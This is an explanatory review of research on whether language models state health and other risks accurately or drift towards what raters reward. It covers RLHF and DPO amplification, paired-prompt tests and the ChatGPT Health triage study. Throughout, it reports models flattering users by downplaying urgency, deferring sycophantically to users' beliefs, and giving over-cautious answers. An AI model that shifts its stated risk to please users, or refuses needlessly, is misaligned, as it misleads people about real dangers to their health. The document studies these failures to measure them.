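# Counterfactual tests of whether language models state risk accurately or as raters prefer

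## What is rater pressure, and how could it change the risk a model states?

People often ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about danger. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information. An answer's *stated risk* is what it conveys about the likelihood or severity of a harm, whether through a number ("about 5%"), a word ("unlikely") or a level of urgency ("go to hospital now"). Developers train these models partly on raters' judgments of which answers are better. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because it is comforting or sounds responsible. *Rater pressure* is the part of a model's stated risk that comes from what raters reward rather than from the facts of the case.

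Suppose two people each tell a chatbot that this morning one arm went weak and their speech slurred for about ten minutes, and that they now feel mostly normal. The first person calmly asks how urgent this is. The chatbot replies that it may have been a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can come before a stroke, and that they should go to an emergency department now. The second person adds that they are frightened and would like to hear that it is probably nothing. The chatbot replies that short episodes often have harmless causes and that a routine appointment will do.

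This pair is an illustration, but existing tests already contain its elements. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations in which the user pushes for a particular answer, includes a stroke case built on the premise that someone who feels mostly normal again can safely wait for a routine appointment. The expected answer is emergency care for sudden weakness or trouble speaking, even if the symptoms improve. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes pleas such as "Make me feel better" among the pressures meant to make a model put soothing the user ahead of clinical accuracy.

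Something close to the illustration has happened in real conversations. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 people in the UK work through medical scenarios, most of them with the help of a 2024 model. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. KIOS reports that only one of the two wrote "the worst headache I've ever had". That phrase gives clinical information as well as expressing distress, so the difference in advice can't be attributed to tone alone.

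Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, controlled the facts much better. They took the records of 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) and gave each case to three models as a clinician's summary, as a neutral first-person account, and as the same account with either a fear of treatment or a fear of going untreated added at the end. Most recommendations did not change. The clearest effect of anxiety was in Claude Opus 4.6. When the patient feared treatment, it moved from a definite recommendation to treat to a non-committal answer in ten cases, and never moved the other way. But the study measured advice about treatment, and a model can change its advice without changing the risk it states. Finding out whether raters contributed to the change also requires looking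 at how their judgments get into a model, not just at its answers.

### From raters' choices to a model's answers

Lambert (2026) describes the standard training sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush and then unrelated scraps of web pages. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. Developers then collect judgments of which of two or more answers is better and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score. In *preference tuning*, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.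 This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pursues the same objective by training the language model directly on pairs of compared answers, without a separate reward model. Despite the word "human" in RLHF, a strong AI model now chooses the better answer in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, so "rater" here covers both people and AI judges.

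The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

How often raters pick the first answer depends only on how much higher its reward is than the second's. They pick it 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, about 55% when its reward is 0.2 higher, and about 73% when it is 1 higher.

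Preference tuning then looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ that earn the highest average reward, minus a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is normally the model as it stood when preference tuning began, so it has usually been through SFT already. A number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

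$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Tuning takes the probability that each answer already had and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty and a strong tilt. (Some papers define $\beta$ the other way up, so that a large value means a strong tilt.)

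Now apply this to stated risk. Suppose that on some question the reference model answers "low risk" 30% of the time and "high risk" the other 70%, that raters give the "low risk" wording 0.2 more reward, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's makes $Z(x)$ cancel, which leaves the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{low})}{\pi^*(\text{high})} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 0.43 \times 7.4 \approx 3.2$$

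Odds of 3.2 to 1 are a probability of about 76%, though nothing about the patient has changed. The raters only slightly preferred "low risk" and would have picked it 55 times in 100 in a direct comparison. The exponential magnifies that preference, so the tuned model doesn't reproduce the 55/45 split.

Besides the reward, the size of the shift depends on $\beta$ and on how often the reference model already gave "low risk". The same 0.2 gap raises "low risk" from 30% to only 34% when $\beta$ is 1, but to 96% when $\beta$ is 0.05. If the reference model gave "low risk" 1% of the time, the original settings raise that to about 7%, and most users would still get the right warning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with what the user believes or wants to hear beyond what the evidence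 supports, but their result holds for any yes-or-no feature of an answer. The shift scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the feature appeared before tuning. It nearly vanishes when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, so rater pressure should show most on borderline cases.

The example also simplifies by giving every "low risk" answer the same reward. Real rewards vary, and the average can then mislead. If all "high risk" answers score 0, nine in ten "low risk" answers score −0.1, and the remaining one in ten (perhaps those with particularly warm phrasing) score +0.5, then "low risk" scores worse on average than "high risk". With $\beta$ at 1, "low risk" becomes a little rarer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the few high scorers multiply the odds of "low risk" by about 15 and raise its probability from 30% to 87%. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in general, so the average score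 of reassuring answers may not be enough to predict whether strong tuning will make them more or less common.

The formula describes the optimum, but actual training uses finite data and stops short of it. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining which way the stated risk shifts than for predicting percentages.

### Four kinds of cautious language

"Low risk" and "high risk" are easy to tell apart. Real answers mix several sorts of caution, and studies often lump them together.

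| Kind | Example for the arm-weakness case | What it does to stated risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge | "I can't be sure from a description, but this sounds minor." | Adds uncertainty; the risk itself may be high or low |
| Warning | "A stroke could follow within days." | Raises it, sometimes with full confidence |
| Referral | "Mention it to your doctor." | Depends on how soon, and to whom |
| Refusal | "I can't answer medical questions." | Leaves it unstated |

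A single "caution" score can be misleading. If the first and third examples were joined, the result would look doubly careful because it contains a hedge and a referral, yet it would tell someone with a possible TIA to wait, which is the unsafe premise of the *MedPRESS* case. The safer answer, "Call an ambulance now", contains no hedge.

These kinds of language also vary separately in practice. Narayan and colleagues counted phrases in answers to anxious patients and found a clinical disclaimer in more than 93% of Claude's answers and almost none of ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT's still had between 1.0 and 1.4 hedging words per hundred. Disclaimers ("I'm not a doctor") are most closely related to referrals, and *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* grades both on one five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice. That scale is reasonable for a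 study of referrals but too coarse for stated risk, since two answers that both refer the user to hospital would get the same grade however differently they describe the danger.

Coding by hand doesn't solve the problem. In *Position*, a paper on over-cautious health answers, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) tagged replies to 21 questions with labels such as unnecessary medical visits, catastrophic thinking and refusal. Their definition of refusal includes sending the user to a health professional, so it overlaps with referral. A second rater checked ten of the replies, and agreement averaged 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0 for the tag about feeding "what if" worries. Ten replies is a very small sample, but the result suggests that measuring caution requires definitions precise enough for two people to apply in the same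 way.

### Pressure towards reassurance, alarm or accuracy

The frightened user's case suggests that rater pressure could push a model towards reassurance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Position*, a paper on whether raters' answers reflect real preferences. When asked which answer is more "helpful", one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. The rater looking for emotional support could choose the soothing answer without believing that the symptoms are harmless.

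But raters can also push towards alarm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate sets of judgments collected for an early assistant at Anthropic. In one, crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply, which training then steered away from. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Too much weight on avoiding harm can yield "safe" replies that don't meet the person's needs. Guo and colleagues argue that such replies can do harm by feeding health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they partly blame companies' worries about liability. Those worries could reach the training data through the instructions that raters receive, though they aren't the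 raters' own preferences. Bean and colleagues also note that developers may have an incentive to make models over-cautious, but the people in their study who used a model did not rate their scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did.

A model is also right to lean somewhat towards caution. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, underestimating an emergency can delay life-saving treatment, while overestimating one mostly uses up healthcare resources. If a user has a 2% chance of a stroke, the model may well be right to recommend a trip to hospital, but it would be wrong to say that the chance is 40%.

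Raters also reward accuracy at least some of the time, so a shift after tuning is not necessarily a distortion. Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing with a user's false belief scored higher than correcting it on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tested, and correction scored higher on most of the rest. If the 0.2 in the worked example had gone to "high risk" instead, "low risk" would have fallen from 30% to about 5%, which would be an improvement for the person with the weak arm.

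One can put this more exactly by splitting the reward into two parts, $r = a + s$, where $a$ is credit for being right about the facts and $s$ is credit for everything else. The odds of "low risk" over "high risk" then change by

$$e^{\Delta a/\beta} \times e^{\Delta s/\beta}$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta s$ are the advantages of "low risk" on each part. Only the second factor is rater pressure. A gap of 0.2 might be all comfort. It might be 0.5 for comfort less 0.3 for being wrong, or it might be 0.2 for being right about a harmless rash. Each of these takes the model from 30% to 76%, so the size of the shift can't tell them apart. (Real rewards may not split this neatly, for instance if raters forgive a soothing tone only when they miss the error, and then the job is harder still.)

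Researchers can separate the two parts in three ways. The first is to use paired prompts, which keep the facts fixed and change one feature, such as tone, audience or stakes. For example, *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (Gökmen, Maden and Zengin, 2026) tested ChatGPT on 24 urgent cases and found that it missed the urgency in 10 answers for patients and 3 for specialists. The second is reward-model attribution, in which researchers add or remove a hedge or a warning and measure how much the reward changes. The third is to ask a base model and its preference-tuned descendants the same questions, which shows whether the stated risk changed during training and, where the intermediate versions are available, at which stage.

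## When the facts stay the same, which changes in the answer are errors?

Paired prompts measure the effect of a feature, such as a frightened tone, by comparing the risks that a model states with and without it. If $R_i(1)$ and $R_i(0)$ are those two risks for scenario $i$, the effect is the average difference over all $N$ scenarios:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R_i(1) - R_i(0)\right]$$

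Suppose a model gives four patients risks of 3%, 12%, 35% and 70% when they write calmly, and 1%, 8%, 28% and 63% when the same patients sound frightened. The differences are −2, −4, −7 and −7 points, so the average effect is −5 points. Each patient's case is the same in both versions, so differences in how sick the patients are cancel in the subtraction. The standard error of the average difference (roughly, how far chance alone would move it) is about 1.2 points. If the frightened prompts had come from four other patients with the same spread of answers, the standard error would have been about 20 points, too large to detect a 5-point drop.

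The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The more strongly the two sets of answers are correlated, the more noise cancels out, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that perfect correlation can reduce the paired variance to zero. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), comparing two models question by question cuts the variance by a third. The reduction should usually be larger when one model answers nearly the same prompt twice.

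Opposite changes can cancel out in an average, though. If fear raises the stated risk by 10 points in half the scenarios and lowers it by 10 in the rest, $\hat{\Delta}$ is zero, so the individual differences are worth checking too. Percentage points can also mislead when risks are small. A fall from 2% to 1% halves the risk, but it counts the same as a fall from 52% to 51%, which hardly matters. Some researchers therefore use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, on which the fall from 2% to 1% is about 18 times as large as the fall from 52% to 51%.

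Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, use log-odds to extend the paired comparison beyond two versions. They had models write 32 prompts about each of 349 factual claims, some from sceptical users and some from credulous ones, and fitted a separate line for each claim. The slope measures how far the belief expressed in the answer moves for each unit of change in the user's belief. The intercept absorbs the claim's own plausibility, which therefore does not affect the slope. In conversation, the current flagship models had average slopes between about 0 and 0.28. These slopes measure agreement with the user, which is close to stated risk but not the same.

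### The probability, the advice and the manner of telling

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move their belongings out of a basement before a storm. The chance of a flood is 2%, moving everything costs £100, and a flood would destroy £2,000 worth of belongings. With $p$ for the probability of harm, $L$ for the loss and $C$ for the cost of the precaution, a standard rule is to take the precaution if

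$$p \times L > C$$

Here $0.02 \times 2{,}000 = 40$, which is less than 100, so the belongings should stay where they are. If they are worth £20,000, then $0.02 \times 20{,}000 = 400$ and the owner should move them. The advice should flip. The 2% should not move, because the value of what is in a basement has no influence on whether water gets in. Another way to put this is that the rule sets a threshold at $C/L$, which falls from 5% to 0.5% as the stakes rise, and the unchanged 2% lies between the two. (The rule assumes that the owner only cares about the average cost. A more cautious owner might move things sooner, but the chance of a flood would still be 2%.)

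If a model gave a probability of "about 10%" after hearing that the belongings were expensive, its advice would be right but its probability would be wrong. An evaluator who scored only the advice would miss this error. Counting every change as an error would also be wrong, because it would penalise a model that kept to 2% and correctly changed its advice. Statements about severity should change too, since losing £20,000 is worse. Urgency is an awkward measure of stated risk because "act now" can reflect a higher probability or a larger loss, so an experiment that varies the stakes should also ask for the probability separately.

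Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold set by the value of each outcome with and without treatment. The article also covers cases in which the probability and the values are not independent, which can invalidate a paired prompt. If a researcher raises the stakes of a fall by changing the patient's age from 45 to 85, the fall becomes more dangerous but also more likely, so a language model would be right to state a higher probability.

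Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' decisions follow their probabilities in this way. In one part of the study, they asked nine models how likely each of 500 patients from a US health survey was to have chronic kidney disease, and whether to test the patient under instructions that implied a threshold of 33%, 20%, 10% or 5%. They expressed each threshold in three equivalent ways: as a percentage, as the relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm, and as a bet. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, followed the instructions more closely than Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act if the choice looked like a bet. So a strong model can change its advice for the right reason. But the researchers asked for the probability without mentioning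 these harms, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher stakes would have changed the probability too.

A model's stated risk might also leave out information that still affects its advice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this. Once we know the stated probability, the model's action should add no information about the outcome. Suppose a model states a 10% risk of stroke for each of 200 people and sends half of them to hospital. If the people it sent have more strokes than the others, its decisions used information that the 10% left out. This could happen if tuning made the stated risks more soothing but didn't change the advice.

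Tone can vary more than anything else in the answer. A chatbot can be gentle with a frightened person and brisk with a doctor, as long as both come away with the same idea of the danger. But a kind phrase like "it's probably nothing" is also a claim about probability. To extract such claims from ordinary prose, Botas and colleagues asked AI judges what odds a person who wrote the answer would consider fair for a bet on the claim. The judges' estimates had a median correlation of 0.77 with those of human readers, which is high enough to compare averages over many answers but too low to judge a single pair without a human reader.

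### When tone carries information

Tone is harder to deal with than stakes, because the way people talk about an illness can be evidence about it. Suppose the facts of a case support a 20% risk of serious illness, and then a relative adds that the patient seems fine. Suppose also that relatives say this in 40% of the cases where the patient is seriously ill and in 50% of the cases where the patient isn't. The ratio of those two figures, 0.8, is the likelihood ratio of the reassurance. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

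$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times 0.8 = 0.20, \qquad \frac{0.20}{1 + 0.20} \approx 16.7\%$$

The relative's remark justifies a drop of 3.3 points, so a model that drops 12 points, from 20% to 8%, over-reacts by about 9. An answer of 8% would be right only if the likelihood ratio were about 0.35, meaning that relatives of seriously ill patients offered this reassurance only about a third as often as other relatives do. A model that stayed at 20% would under-react by 3.3 points.

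Hardly anyone knows the real ratio. *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern*, a study of children evaluated for sepsis in emergency departments, found an association between parents' concern and both bacterial infection and admission to intensive care, but none with sepsis. So parents' concern can be informative about some outcomes and not others. The setting may matter too. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019) note in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* that earlier studies in primary care had linked parents' concern to serious bacterial infection. A researcher without such data can still try a range of plausible ratios and check whether the model's shift falls outside all of them.

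### Measuring departures from Bayes' rule

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get round the missing ratio by asking the model for its own. For an outcome $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$, they ask how likely $X$ is, how likely $E$ would be if $X$ were true, and how likely $E$ would be if $X$ were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to state after seeing the evidence:

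$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{\hat{P}(E \mid X)\,\hat{P}(X)}{\hat{P}(E \mid X)\,\hat{P}(X) + \hat{P}(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - \hat{P}(X))}$$

They compare this with what the model states in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party who believes that $X$ will happen, and with a user who believes it. They include the third party because anyone's opinion might carry some information. If the user's opinion moves the answer further than the same opinion from the third party, the extra movement is more plausibly sycophancy.

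The size of that extra movement varied greatly among the six models in the main results. When the researchers asked directly for a probability, it was 0.07 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. Those shifts would raise a 20% risk estimate to about 21% and 44%. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40 in total, but 0.32 of that also occurred in the third-party condition. Without that condition, the full 0.40 would have been attributed to the user.

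The effect on Bayesian error depended on whether the model had over-reacted or under-reacted to the evidence. Where a model had already gone beyond its own Bayesian answer, a further push from the user increased the error almost inevitably, since raising a figure that is already too high moves it further off. Where the model had under-reacted, the push usually brought it closer. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error rose by 0.097 in the over-reacting cases and fell by 0.104 in the under-reacting ones, so the overall change was tiny. Atwell and colleagues regard the improvement as accidental, since social pressure happened to cancel a reasoning fault.

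Their benchmark includes the evidence $E$ but gives the opinion itself no weight, which is an important gap. In the relative's case, the correct answer would stay at 20%, so the model that said 8% would be off by 12 points, and even a model that said 16.7% would be off by 3.3. The third-party condition only partly makes up for this, because a relative at the bedside may know more than a stranger. A model can also agree perfectly with its own probabilities when all of them are wrong. The tasks were about how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable, so they didn't measure stated risk in medicine or other areas where people usually ask about danger.

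One result suggests that training can reduce a model's extra shift towards the user's opinion but increase its shift towards a third party's. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its most Bayesian answers. When they again asked directly for a probability, the extra shift towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards the third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The model therefore still moved a long way towards whatever opinion it was given.

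### Over-deference and ordinary updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this is to be expected. Models usefully revise their answers when new information enters the conversation, and on their account, deference to a user's false belief is a failure of that process. The model gives the user's unsupported word too much weight, but it uses much the same process to accept a correction from a textbook.

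Researchers took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong option, attributed to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the user changed them more often than an acquaintance did. When the researchers stated a source's past accuracy, the models followed more accurate sources more often. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's option.

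The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models could use the information about who would read the answer. This counts against the idea that models agree with users only when doing so could please them. It doesn't rule out rater pressure, because a habit of agreeing that raters rewarded during training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

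A model that resists users' suggestions may also resist correct information. In a mixed set of questions, where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestions came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Prompts that told models to resist the user lowered adoption from both users and trustworthy sources, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two drops. In two small open models, the researchers then set to zero 1,000 weights selected using only examples of sycophancy. Deference to users fell, but so did the uptake of correct answers from reliable sources, while performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. When they selected weights using reliable sources instead, about a third were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new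 examples. This suggests that the two behaviours share some, but not all, of the same basis.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off after using DPO to train four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 54 points less often when given a relevant reference note. The trade-off didn't appear on a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, where the same training cut giving-in by 42 points and raised correction by about 10. Training on both goals at once reduced the trade-off elsewhere.

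Neither study asked for probabilities of harm, so their evidence about stated risk is indirect. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also leave open how much weight a user's word deserves outside the clear cases, and they use Bayes' rule to judge updates, not to describe how models work. They found no consistent evidence that factual deference shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback on a user's work, or with excessive validation of a user's subjective judgements or moral views. Their results may therefore not apply to the frightened patient who wants to hear that it's nothing, since that patient may be seeking comfort more than asserting a fact. Still, the results are a good reason to include real new evidence in any paired test. A model whose stated risk never changed would get a perfect score on tone but be useless to a patient whose symptoms were getting worse.

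### Controls for a sound pair

For the case of brief arm weakness and slurred speech, a fuller set of prompts might look like this:

| Sentence added to the case | What the stated risk should do |
| --- | --- |
| None | Serve as the baseline |
| "I'm writing this on my phone." | Stay the same |
| "I'm sure it's nothing." | Fall slightly at most |
| "I'm sure it's a stroke." | Rise slightly at most |
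| "It has just happened again." | Rise |

The irrelevant sentence is necessary because models react to almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They then rechecked an earlier study of how gender and style affect medical triage, using a paraphrase as the baseline, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Repeating the same prompt was not a sufficient baseline. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the model's own randomness, but 12 of those disappeared when compared with the paraphrase.

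The baseline edit should also be about as large as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of words changed by a harmless paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. Truly harmless edits are hard to find. Their irrelevant sentence was "A family member came with me to the appointment", but people may bring relatives along when they feel worse. If a baseline edit changes the meaning, the test becomes too strict, and a feature that changes answers no more often than the baseline may still have an effect.

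Prompts that push in both directions help separate agreement with the user from a general reaction to emotional language. Suppose the neutral prompt gets 20%, "I'm sure it's nothing" gets 24% and "I'm sure it's a stroke" gets 32%. The two nudged versions average 28%, which is 8 points above neutral, and the user's opinion accounts for only 4 points either way. Someone who tried only the stroke version would attribute the whole 12-point rise to agreement. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, built a measure on opposed nudges like these and found that most of the six models they tested followed the nudge on most tasks. Their score compares the two nudged versions with each other, so it would detect the 8-point gap between 24% and 32%, but measuring the general rise also requires the neutral version.

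The prompt with real evidence checks that the test can detect a change. Yang and colleagues ran an equivalent check by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The swap flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers. To claim that a feature has no effect, researchers also need to decide beforehand how small a shift counts as none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance. It also resamples whole questions when estimating uncertainty, because paraphrases of the same case are not independent.

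People should also check that the facts really match, particularly if a language model rewrote the prompts, since automatic rewriting often changes more than it should. Botas and colleagues used two AI judges to remove prompts that contained new evidence. The judges agreed on 98.4% of prompts, but mostly because they rarely flagged any, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. For medical cases, a better check would be to have a separate group of clinicians estimate the risk for each version. If the estimates differ between versions, either the added words contain evidence or the clinicians are themselves responding to tone. Asking the clinicians which words changed their estimate would help to distinguish these explanations.

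## Does stated risk change when only the wording or tone changes?

The best-known test of this kind is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched the month before, changed its advice when patients mentioned that family or friends had played down their symptoms. The advice changed in borderline cases, but by less than press reports suggested and not reliably towards less urgent care.

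### A friend who thinks it's nothing

The researchers wrote each of 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added results such as blood tests. They gave each version to ChatGPT Health 16 times, covering every combination of four features: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender, the remark from family or friends, and an obstacle to getting care. Each of the 960 answers had to contain a short explanation, a confidence percentage and a letter for urgency: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. The researchers didn't ask how likely a dangerous condition was, so the study covers only part of stated risk.

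For half of the 60 vignettes, three physicians accepted either of two neighbouring letters. In one of these borderline cases, they accepted both C and D for a patient with repeated, brief numbness in one arm, which could be a TIA.

In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's letter differed from its answer to the reference prompt (a white man, no remark, no obstacle) in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) without the remark and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Advisory Board (2026) wrongly reported this as ChatGPT Health being almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. The share of changed answers rose only fourfold, and the odds ratio includes changes in either direction.

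The odds ratio of 11.7 is much larger than four because the researchers used a model that lets each case have its own tendency to change, and estimated how much the remark multiplies the odds within a case. Dividing the pooled odds gives only about 4.5. For example, if the letters in two cases change 10% and 0.1% of the time without the remark, multiplying the odds by 11.7 in each case raises those rates to about 57% and 1.2%. The average rate across the two cases rises from about 5% to 29%, an odds ratio of only 7.6. Both kinds of odds ratio are legitimate, but neither measures how many times more often the letter changes.

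The direction of the changes matters more for judging rater pressure, but the evidence on direction is thin. In their published reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 21 of the 40 changes went towards less urgent care, which leaves 19 towards more urgent care. Because 8 of the 40 changes happened without the remark, the 32 that happened with it could include 13 to 21 towards less urgent care and 11 to 19 towards more urgent care. These figures fit either a slight overall push towards reassurance or a slight push the other way. It is therefore safe to conclude that the remark made the advice less stable, but not that it made the advice more reassuring.

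Most of the changes were also medically harmless by the study's standard. Only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lower of the two acceptable letters. In the urgent and emergency cases with a single correct letter, ChatGPT Health gave too low a letter in 17.9% of answers without the remark and 13.4% with it. This is the opposite of what people feared, but the difference could easily be chance.

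Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, reports in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that ChatGPT Health often recognised dangerous findings in its explanations and still reassured the patient. This happened whether or not the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In extracts from the asthma case, it treated the ability to speak in full sentences as a good sign either way, and told every patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, although the physicians had chosen the emergency department.

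The study did not test an irrelevant sentence as a baseline, and Ramaswamy and colleagues confirm that they tried no alternative wordings of the prompt. The obstacle to care can partly substitute for that baseline because it also added text. It raised the rate of changed answers only from 7.1% to 9.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the effect of the remark probably isn't just a reaction to a longer prompt. But the 240 answers with the remark come from only 15 borderline scenarios, which is one reason for the wide confidence interval.

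### Is the remark evidence?

A friend's remark may carry some information, like the relative's reassurance in the earlier worked example. The Bayesian benchmark of Atwell and colleagues gives no weight to such opinions, so every change would count as an error. That seems too strict here, particularly because ChatGPT Health was instructed to base its answer only on the information in the message, which included the remark.

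Borderline cases make the problem worse, because a small and reasonable update can change the letter. Suppose a model chooses D whenever the probability of an emergency is above 10%, and a friend's reassurance again has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. A patient at 11% drops to 9%, and the letter changes from D to C, while a patient at 20% stays well above the threshold and keeps the letter D. The letter changes for any case that starts between 10% and about 12.2%, which would be about 15% of borderline cases if they were spread evenly between 5% and 20%.

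These numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly sensible model could change its letter about as often as ChatGPT Health did. The rate of changes alone therefore doesn't establish an over-reaction. The upward changes are harder to defend. At least 11 of the 32 answers that changed with the remark became more urgent, and a friend's reassurance is a poor reason to hurry to hospital. (A model might suspect that the friend is dangerously complacent, or the change might come from one of the other features in the prompt, or from chance.)

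The test would have been much more informative with a numerical probability and an opposite remark, from a friend who thinks the symptoms are serious. The probability would show whether the original remark moved the estimate by 2 points or by 20. Like the opposed nudges in SWAY, the pair of remarks would show whether the model's answers shifted toward the friend's opinion or were just unstable near the boundary.

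### Does the answer format cause the failures?

Most of the press coverage was about another result from the same study: ChatGPT Health gave too low a letter in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies. OpenAI objected in a statement to Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design doesn't reflect how people typically talk to ChatGPT about health. In March, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) blamed the requirement to choose a letter, in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*.

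The study's clearest evidence came from one asthma case. When the models had to answer by choosing a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in prose, all three recommended it in all 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

The team later ran a larger test with the 60 original vignettes and six models, and it didn't support the general claim. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say so plainly in the revised version of their paper. This time, prose produced more apparent failures than letters did:

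| Patient's message and form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated below D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording, original answer format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The emergency column covers only four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Two AI judges converted the prose answers into letters, and every emergency answer they scored below D got a C. Many of these answers were conditional. For a diabetic patient with no test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had to score the main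 recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored "today" as C, "within 24–48 hours". When the researchers asked for a letter in reply to the same message, all 12 answers were D.

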